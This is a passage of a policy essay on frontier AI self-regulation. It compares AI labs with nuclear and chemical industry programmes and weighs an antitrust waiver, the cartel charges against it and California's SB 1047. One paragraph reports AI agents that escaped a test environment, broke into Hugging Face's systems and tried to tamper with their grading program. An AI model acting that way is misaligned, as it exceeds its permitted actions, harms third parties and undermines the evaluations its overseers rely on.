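For years almost nobody outside the companies checked whether they followed the codes. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that a campaign group contacted members' plants in 1998 and found that only a quarter were willing and able to share information that the programme required them to make public. The association had introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these were not audits and did not look for breaches of regulations.

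In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors from 2005, and every member had to complete its first round by the end of 2007. Two studies compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data from 1996 to 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

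These results may reflect the auditors' task, which was to certify that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not to set any level of emissions. There may also have been little left to gain as government rules expanded. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, reports that these rules covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. Defenders of lab-run standards could cite this increase as some support, since the law came to cover most of what the industry had asked of itself.

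Outside certification has worked better elsewhere. The same draft describes two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard, which found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. That standard also certifies management systems rather than emissions, so what the auditors check cannot fully explain why the results differ. An auditor who confirms that an AI lab followed its safety framework may be useful, but these studies give little reason to assume that the lab's models will be safer as a result.

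### Which industry frontier AI resembles

Both industries had a shared reputation to protect, so a shared reputation alone does not make self-regulation work. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what the public thinks without changing what the members do. Utilities could not have done this after a meltdown. They also knew that the country could manage without them. By contrast, Taylor and Wolak observe that banks fear collective punishment less because people consider finance essential. Trouble at one AI lab can affect others. When the government forced Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, OpenAI restricted its own next release. But as more businesses depend on AI, the labs' position will look more like the banks' than the utilities', and a lab may even gain customers from a rival's accident.

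Performance is harder to observe in frontier AI than in nuclear power or chemicals. INPO can count automatic shutdowns, and researchers could evaluate Responsible Care because federal law required plants to publish their emissions. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Nuclear plants also had a financial reason to perform well, since a plant that avoids unplanned shutdowns sells more electricity, while a lab that delays a model for more testing earns nothing from it in the meantime. INPO's inspectors can also return to a plant and have faults corrected, but inspectors could not do this for an open-weight model after its release.

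Limited competition is the hardest condition for the labs to meet. When INPO began, regulation kept utilities from competing much with one another, so a utility lost very little when its engineers helped another company's plant. The labs sell similar products to the same customers, and it is hard to imagine OpenAI inviting Anthropic's engineers to inspect an unreleased model. Outside evaluators could replace the peers, but they would lack some of the peers' practical experience and could not embarrass a chief executive in quite the same way.

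INPO survived the arrival of competition in electricity. Its members kept sharing safety information and withheld only information such as costs and marketing data. But a utility sells power at the market price and does not lose customers because another plant runs well. Even so, Taylor and Wolak feared that competition would tempt owners to take risks. A nuclear plant spends about $15 to produce a megawatt-hour, and in the summer of 2011 the price in Texas reached $3,000. When prices are that high, an owner who should shut down for a safety check has a strong reason to wait. A lab in a close race to release its next model faces a similar temptation most of the time.

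The labs could more easily copy INPO's refusal to lobby. INPO does not promote nuclear power to the public or to legislators, because doing so would damage its credibility. Responsible Care, by contrast, belonged to a trade association founded to protect its members from harmful regulation. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a national commission recommended that the oil industry create its own version of INPO to supplement government oversight. The commission doubted that the American Petroleum Institute could set standards reliably while also being the industry's chief lobbyist, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. The charter of an AI standards body could likewise ban promotion and lobbying.

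INPO also had the NRC behind it, which can order a plant to close and which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. The American government can also stop an AI model, but it has no settled procedure for doing so. Until it has one, a lab cannot know whether cooperating with a standards body would protect it, and the body cannot tell a stubborn member what will happen if it keeps refusing.

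A successful private body may also encourage its regulator to do less. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quoted an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". In March 2026 the NRC voted for further changes to its oversight, citing the industry's improved performance. Together with changes made in 2025 or still proposed, these would cut baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). If INPO's influence depends on the NRC as much as Rees thought, the cut may weaken INPO as well as the NRC, though the effect could take years to show.

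As far as the reports show, the labs' planned body has no link to insurance either, so its members would have to punish each other themselves. Responsible Care's association was reluctant to punish its members. King and Lenox attribute this partly to antitrust law, which often restricts the penalties competitors can impose on one another and applies equally to the labs.

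## The request for an antitrust waiver and the charge of a cartel

Antitrust law, which helped make the chemical association reluctant to punish its members, also limits what the labs may agree to. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the American government to relax that law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the labs to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Training would continue, but each lab would take enough time to make its models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that it had.

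Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI now did much of the work of building better AI, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an accident in July. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, a large group of AI agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to tamper with the program grading them.

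Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objected that he did not explain how he reached this forecast. The objection matters because the case for a waiver now, instead of a law later, depends on time being short.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what the others did. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The agreement among labs is the legally difficult part. The law firm Holland & Knight suggests that it could consist of checkpoints. For example, a model that can break into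 software at a certain success rate would have to pass particular safety tests before work on it continued. According to the firm, Amodei also suggested limits on computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

Amodei wrote that the government would not have to join these talks, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, The Korea Times, 2026). The waiver may cover few subjects, but one of them is how fast competitors should improve their main product. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) described it as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

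Amodei preferred regulation to a waiver. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he called regulating all American frontier companies the most effective method because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

### Who calls it a cartel

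Aidan Gomez of Cohere made the charge the next day, citing historical examples. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, but it never published criteria for joining them. Cohere's essay notes that 25 years later there were still only three, and that they went on to give top ratings to securities backed by subprime mortgages. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that because cars were complex and safety-critical, manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

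The ratings example is a good warning about having official evaluators without a way for newcomers to join them. The car example fits less well because that exemption covered each manufacturer's contracts with its own dealers, whereas Amodei wants an agreement among rivals, which antitrust law treats more severely. If anything, Gomez's comparison understates the legal problem. The car example does show how an industry can use a safety argument to win an exemption that also protects its sales.

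Gomez has a commercial interest in the dispute because Cohere benefits from distrust of the big American labs, though that doesn't make his account of the history wrong. Cohere sells models that customers run on their own systems, and it has released some under open licences. It markets this as a way to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. When the American government forced Anthropic's models offline in June, Cohere reported a surge of enquiries. In September it signed a merger agreement with Germany's Aleph Alpha that valued the combined company at about $20 billion, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026).

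The Trump administration had dismissed the request as "moat-digging" by 7 October, Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). He wrote that AI companies had by then approached both Congress and federal regulators, seeking a broad exemption. The administration has its own reasons to refuse, since it wants American labs to outpace China's and opposes most AI regulation. Trump asked why the companies would seek regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question is hard to reconcile with the charge of moat-digging, which implies that the companies would profit.

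Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption. The suspicion is bipartisan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative argued that heavy regulation would crush new companies while established ones could afford it.

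On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development, which reduced the value of the subscriptions. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs and their lawyers stand to gain money from the suit, because successful private antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their damages.

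The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour is not enough and that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an actual agreement. Miller wrote that the other executives endorsed variations on Amodei's idea, which suggests they had not agreed on common terms. But The Information reported that the labs were already talking before the essay appeared. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand records of those talks.

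The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act even without an agreement. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to propose terms for ending a price war. His only rival did not accept, but the FTC treated the invitation itself as unlawful. Amodei's essay differs from that call because he asked the government for permission, and the law generally protects such requests.

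The subscribers' position is narrower than the word "cartel" suggests. They object to the labs making a private agreement before anyone has granted an antitrust exemption, but not to a lab slowing down alone, to the labs asking Congress for regulation, or even to their asking for an exemption.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so the courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. Under the rule of reason, a court decides whether an agreement is unreasonable by weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. Some agreements, however, are illegal per se, meaning that the court condemns them without hearing any justification. These include fixing prices, rigging bids, dividing up markets and, in most cases, limiting output.

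Whether a court applies the per se rule or the rule of reason usually decides an antitrust case. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that labs that paused together would be rivals agreeing to keep products off the market, so a court that saw the pause as an output restriction would find it illegal per se. He cites the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that such agreements are ordinarily illegal per se. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case because college sport cannot exist unless teams agree on some rules, but it still struck down the limit on televised football. The labs could hardly claim the same exception, since they have been making products for years without such agreements.

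Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Because Congress had decided that competition is good for buyers, an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

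The Court's reasoning may allow the labs some coordination on safety. It said that competition improves "all elements of a bargain", including safety. A buyer can, at least in principle, choose a safe product, but someone killed in an attack that a model helped to plan was never part of the bargain. Felstead therefore thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. The distinction is imperfect, though, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the engineers' association still lost its case.

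### How standards bodies break the law

Competitors often write standards together, and courts usually judge this work under the rule of reason. A common plug or a fire code can help customers and make it easier for new firms to enter a market. But two Supreme Court cases show how members of a standards body can use a standard to harm a rival.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. Hydrolevel sold a new version with a time delay. An executive of the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He and the chairman helped plan a letter asking the society whether the code allowed a delay. The chairman then prepared the society's reply, which implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff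 showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though the society had gained nothing, partly because liability would give it a reason to control its volunteers.

In that case, two insiders abused a standard that was itself harmless by the way they interpreted it. An AI standards body could have the same problem if a lab's employee helped decide whether a rival's unusual safeguard met the rules. Such questions would come up often, because AI developers keep changing their methods.

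*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a National Fire Protection Association vote on whether to let builders run electrical wires through plastic pipes as well as steel ones. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Many state and local governments routinely turned the association's electrical code into law, so the steel producers argued that they had been lobbying governments, which antitrust law allows. The Court disagreed because a private body whose members have a financial stake in its decisions is not a legislature, even if legislatures usually copy what it writes.

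Because lobbying is protected, the labs may openly ask Congress for a law that would ruin their smaller competitors, but they may not pack a private standards committee to get the same rule, even if Congress would probably have adopted it. The law is stricter about influencing the committee because nobody elected its members.

A 2004 amendment to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives standards developers some antitrust protection. Courts must judge their standards development under the rule of reason, and developers that have notified the Justice Department and the FTC are liable only for actual losses. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, and a way to appeal. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up the Standards Authority as a closed group of three, it might not qualify. If they opened it up, the Authority would gain protection, but the labs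 would still be exposed to triple damages because the amendment does not cover the companies that take part.

### One agreement in three versions

The legal risk depends on what the labs agree to do. If they only share incident reports, a court would judge the agreement under the rule of reason and would probably allow it. For example, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI might tell the other labs how its agents escaped so that they could close the same gap. The main risk is that a report about an unreleased model can reveal what the model can do and when customers might get it. Leaving out prices and release plans would remove most of the risk.

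It also matters who gets the information, because a warning that reaches every developer is much easier to defend than one that only a consortium's members receive. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a consortium that uses the company's Mythos model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure, and its members get a version of the model that others cannot use. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that a ProMarket article argued in April that this arrangement could violate Section 1.

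Suppose the labs also adopt a common test, such as one for how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon. Each lab runs the test and decides alone what to do about the result. This is ordinary standard-setting under the rule of reason, and probably lawful. *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube* show how it could go wrong. aicentral observes that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model gets past it.

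The test would be much riskier if the members agreed to use it against outsiders. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas heaters alleged that an industry association had unfairly denied the heaters its seal of approval and that member gas companies then refused to supply gas for them. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed. In AI, the large cloud companies would be making a similar agreement if they agreed not to host any model without the standards body's certificate.

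Finally, suppose the labs promise one another to withhold any model that fails a safety test. This is an agreement about output, so they risk per se illegality, and no lawyer could confidently tell them it was legal. They could argue for the rule of reason because a promise not to sell a product until it passes a safety test restricts only unsafe products and resembles a quality standard. That argument is fairly good if each lab withholds only its own failed model and may release it after fixing the fault. It is much weaker if one lab's failure stops the others from releasing theirs.

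The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, a scheme for stopping other developers when one stops. A developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities and, if the model fails, pauses and notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models. The developers investigate and reduce the danger, and everyone resumes once models meet set safety thresholds. The reasoning is sensible because labs build their models in similar ways, so a rival's model will often have the same capabilities a few months later.

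Felstead compares several versions of the scheme. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but the pause will probably not hold. If the labs sign a formal agreement, a court may well find it illegal per se. A middle option is for each lab to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one firm's failure would still hold back another firm's product.

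He also identifies a deeper problem, which is that a pause needs commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, and each of these is also evidence of an illegal agreement. In his 1964 work on oligopoly, George Stigler argued that cartels tend to break down because members cannot tell when the others are secretly cheating. Evaluators inside every lab would expose cheating on a cartel agreement just as effectively as cheating on a safety agreement.

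### Guidance and exemptions

It is unclear how much antitrust law holds the labs back. Just Security calls fear of it "a central factor" deterring them from working together on safety, but acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries also play a part. Altman's willingness to start without an exemption suggests that the fear is smaller, at least for sharing information and agreeing on tests. They could both be right, since those activities carry the least legal risk. Felstead's prediction that a lab's lawyers would advise against an agreed pause is hard to dispute. Even a lab that expected to win would face years of litigation, and state attorneys general could sue regardless of what the federal government decided.

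Official guidance would help a little. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which had described collaborations the agencies would normally not challenge. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, said the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, took comments until May and had issued no replacement by July, according to aicentral. Several commenters asked the agencies to protect safety cooperation among AI labs, Felstead reports. Another proposed a safe zone for research collaborations with up to 25 percent of a market, which would be of little use to labs that together hold most of their market.

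The agencies could issue new guidelines on when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, but these would not bind courts or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. Business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement, do not bind them either. The full waiver Amodei asked for would therefore need an Act of Congress.

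Seven weeks before the essay, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that would provide an antitrust waiver. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The bill itself, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), goes much further. It would let companies share information and assistance about serious AI security risks, and agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI if their exclusive purpose was to reduce such risks. The listed risks include help with weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a dangerous way, so the bill would cover most of what Amodei wants.

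Under the bill, companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction before agreeing on a delay. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their action served another purpose. This test is demanding because every release has commercial consequences for the companies. A plaintiff could quote Amodei's remark that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

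But the companies would only have to notify the department, not get its approval. The bill sets no waiting period and no date by which a delay must end. It also requires the department to keep the notice confidential, so a developer harmed by the agreement might never learn of it. By contrast, outsiders caught the Nasdaq dealers because the dealers' quotes were public.

The bill is also less strict than its sponsors' summary suggests. The summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as conduct that stays illegal. The bill's clause to that effect applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreements on delay. An agreement to fix prices would presumably fail the purpose test anyway, but a boycott is less certain to fail it. If several labs and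 cloud companies agreed to limit the use of an open-weight model because it could help hackers, they might sincerely claim that safety was their only purpose.

An earlier version was stricter. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered to the annual defence bill in June, required notice to the FTC as well as the Attorney General. It also withdrew the exemption if either found that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the Senate bill, the Attorney General could stop an agreement only if the companies failed to prove their good faith and purpose, or if the agreement was likely to increase the security risks overall. A delay that reduced the risk slightly but harmed competition badly could therefore remain legal.

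Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Resistance has grown since the essay, with legislators, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioning whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a structure that safety talks could use until Washington has better leadership.

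Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers an existing model for supervised talks. It gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they join a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors. The Attorney General must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not serve the purpose, and officials take part in the meetings. The government used this section in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress wrote it for defence preparedness and mostly to increase supply, so it would be an awkward basis for slowing AI down. But Congress could copy its safeguards, which are considerably stronger than those in the Banks and Schiff bill.

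### Would a slowdown pay?

An ordinary cartel produces less so that it can charge more. Labs that slowed down would not necessarily serve fewer customers or raise their prices, but they could still gain because they would spend less trying to overtake one another.

Suppose two labs each earn $12 billion a year from their models after running costs, and a new model costs $3 billion to train. If each releases three models a year to keep up with the other, each makes $3 billion in profit. If they agree to release two, each saves $3 billion and doubles its profit, while customers wait longer for better models. Now suppose a third developer stays out of the agreement, keeps releasing three models a year, and takes a third of the labs' revenue. Each lab then earns $8 billion, spends $6 billion on training and keeps $2 billion, which is less than it made before the agreement.

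The figures are invented, but they show the two important outcomes. A slowdown is profitable if the other labs join or are too far behind to benefit, and it loses money if they can catch up. Meta and the Chinese developers have not joined this slowdown. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that a cartel will form, because Mark Zuckerberg does not want to take part and technology executives seem too competitive to sustain one. A voluntary slowdown among a few labs would therefore be a poor way to make money.

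A slowdown that the government imposed on everyone would be more profitable, and Il Foglio makes this point central to its case. It argues that Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks governments to impose it on competitors, turning that burden into an advantage. This strategy, known as raising rivals' costs, doesn't require a cartel. Yet a sincere safety advocate would ask for the same thing, because a rule that leaves out the most careless developer does little good. Amodei's preference for rules that cover everyone is therefore poor evidence of his motives either way.

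A slowdown tends to preserve the labs' current ranking, which benefits the leader most, and Karpf considers Anthropic the leader. Lagging labs would also save on training, but they have less reason to agree. Musk's support is therefore slightly harder to explain as a search for cartel profits than Amodei's. Shared ownership also complicates the question of who benefits, because Alphabet, which owns Google, holds a stake in Anthropic and so recovers some of what Google loses to it.

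The steps the labs took on their own are somewhat better evidence. A company that wanted only the profits of a joint slowdown would gain little by going first, as Anthropic did when it delayed training for six weeks. But the delay was short, and nobody outside the company can confirm it.

The terms of an agreement would be better evidence of whether it is a cartel than anyone's motives. A safety agreement should apply only to models that fail a published test and should end when the developer has fixed the fault, whereas a cartel would hold back safe models as well and would prefer a restriction with no end. If the labs put the money they saved into safety work, most of the extra profit in the example would also disappear. By these standards, Amodei's checkpoints look much more like safety rules than a general limit on computing power would, since a general limit would also slow models that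 had shown no danger.

### The race to cut safety

The best defence of coordination is that competition does not reward the kind of safety at issue. Customers have little reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack a power grid, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Each lab therefore does better by spending less on such safety and releasing sooner, whatever its rivals do, even if all the labs would prefer that everyone took more care. Felstead quotes a paper by Amanda Askell and others that calls this a collective action problem.

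The labs' conduct supports this. Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment because it did not want to be bound while its competitors moved ahead, and the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks take rivals' behaviour into account. Felstead's other example is weaker. Tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to the labs' inability to trust one another. But Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. A lab that saw no use for a pause would not have paused even if it had trusted the others.

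The argument answers those who say that a worried company should simply slow down alone, but it does not show that the companies should write the common rule themselves. A legislature can end the race just as well, and Felstead points out that the antitrust problem would then largely disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He considers legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term. The subscribers suing the labs would not object to a law either.

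The remaining argument for a waiver is speed. If Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months is roughly right, a supervised agreement could take effect before a statute, and the harm to competition from a short delay would be small compared with the harm it might prevent. If he is wrong by several years, Congress would have given the leading labs an exemption that they didn't need and would probably try to keep. An expiry date would limit the harm from that mistake, but the Banks and Schiff bill does not have one. Amodei himself has since put more emphasis on legislation. In a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that his second essay, published at the end of November, sets out five principles for it, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

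## Open-weight developers and the fight over California's SB 1047

A statute would remove most of the labs' antitrust problem, but it could burden open-weight developers as much as a private standard would. Californians argued over that burden clause by clause in 2024, when they debated SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of very large models to guard against catastrophes. Most of open-weight developers' current complaints about common standards came up in that debate, as did some of the better replies. People usually said "open source" rather than "open-weight", though many developers who publish a model's weights keep its training data private.

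### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that reached the governor, covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Wiener had at first set a threshold only for computing power, and he added the minimum cost because he was "not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that the most advanced models as of June 2024 had taken roughly a tenth of that computing power, so the bill mostly covered models that nobody had built yet.

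Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, publish it with any necessary redactions, and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to take reasonable care to install safeguards, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

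Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, but only if the violation had harmed someone or created an imminent danger. For a model just over the bill's threshold, the first penalty could have reached $10 million. Developers would have written their own protocols and run their own tests, as they do under their safety frameworks, but the state could have penalized them for such violations.

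### Shutdown and modified copies

The requirement that developers be able to shut down their models caused the most alarm. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted an open letter from the AI Alliance, a group of companies and researchers who favour open development. The alliance objected that a developer would have to halt its model and every derivative of it, which is impossible once other people have downloaded the weights.

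That objection is sound, but it applies to a rule that had already been removed from the bill. An early draft defined a shutdown as stopping every copy on computers controlled by the developer or a data-centre operator, which seemed to include copies that other people ran on rented machines. The draft exempted copies under certain standard licences, but the California Chamber of Commerce found the exemption hard to interpret and too narrow. In June the committee limited the duty on derivatives to those the developer controls, and the final text applied the same limit to the model itself. A developer that published its weights would have needed the ability to shut down only its own copies. The committee assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

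It was harder to settle who would be responsible for a model after someone else had fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further on new data. Under the final text, a company that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less had no obligations and that no agency could change the $10 million figure. The amendment protected the many startups that adapt other companies' models.

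It helped the original model's developer less. The committee admitted that small amounts of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. According to leaked figures that the committee treated with some caution, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI reported that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. By these figures, the original training used about 65 million times as much data. A stranger could therefore alter a published model with very little data, and the original developer had to anticipate this before release. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee that a model would remain safe when it could be modified in so many ways.

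The August amendments reduced the problem but did not remove it. Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance", and they were not responsible for harm that their model had not materially enabled. Calvin wrote that the original developer would not be liable if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Read literally, the final definition of a derivative even excluded copies that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. This was probably a drafting error, and it would not have helped developers much, because they still had to test what could happen if someone removed the safeguards.

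The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion did not apply if the only other source was another covered model, so a developer could not have used an earlier careless release to excuse its own. OpenAI's framework is looser on this point because it lets the company adjust its requirements after a rival releases a dangerous system.

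After the amendments, the ban on risky releases was the main burden on open-weight developers. Suppose two companies train equally capable models that could each help someone attack a power grid. One runs its model on its own servers, screens requests and blocks suspicious users, while the other publishes the weights. The ban could allow the first release and forbid the second. *SB 1047 is Amended*, a post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, called the amended bill "a kind of purgatory for open models".

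He was right that the bill could have had this effect. But better drafting would not have fixed it, because the difference in treatment came from a difference in risk. A rule that ignored whether safeguards still work once a model's weights are published would be easier on open-weight developers but worse for safety.

### Who supported it and who opposed it

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, also supported it, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Anthropic gave the bill qualified support after Wiener adopted many of the changes it had proposed. It concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs but that some parts were still "concerning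 or ambiguous", as quoted in West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

The opponents included the Chamber of Commerce, two technology trade associations, Meta and OpenAI. Meta's state policy manager said the company shared Wiener's goals but worried about the bill's effect on innovation, "particularly on open source innovation", the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. People had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 model 20 million times since April. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that startups feared Meta would stop publishing its models to reduce its liability, leaving companies that cannot afford to train their own with nothing to build on. Exempting startups from the law would not have addressed this concern, because they could still have lost access to Meta's models.

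OpenAI's opposition fits poorly with the theory that closed labs use safety rules to burden open ones. Under that theory, OpenAI should have favoured a law that was harder on Meta than on itself. Instead, the company argued that the federal government should act, and Wiener complained that it had not criticised any specific provision, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. This doesn't refute the theory, since a company may oppose a burden on itself even when its rivals would bear a heavier one. It does suggest that the closed labs did not see state regulation as an opportunity in 2024, though the same may not be true of a standard they write themselves.

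Both sides cited the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) presented them as a step towards the national approach it preferred to state law. Wiener's office replied that the bill only "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". The bill would have added fairly little beyond paperwork and legal risk for companies that were keeping their commitments, and any commitments they were not keeping were a poor reason to reject it.

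### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it by 29 votes to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed it a month later. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act alone if Congress did not act, but he objected that the bill used a model's size and cost to measure its danger. Smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law might give the public a false sense of security. The bill also took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

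Newsom did not mention open source, and his reasoning offers open-weight developers little reassurance. The $100 million minimum protected small developers, and he treated it as a flaw. A law that applied to any dangerous model would probably cover more small companies. A law based on how people use a model would also be difficult for open-weight developers, who often do not know who is running their models or for what purpose.

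### Fixed costs and impossible duties

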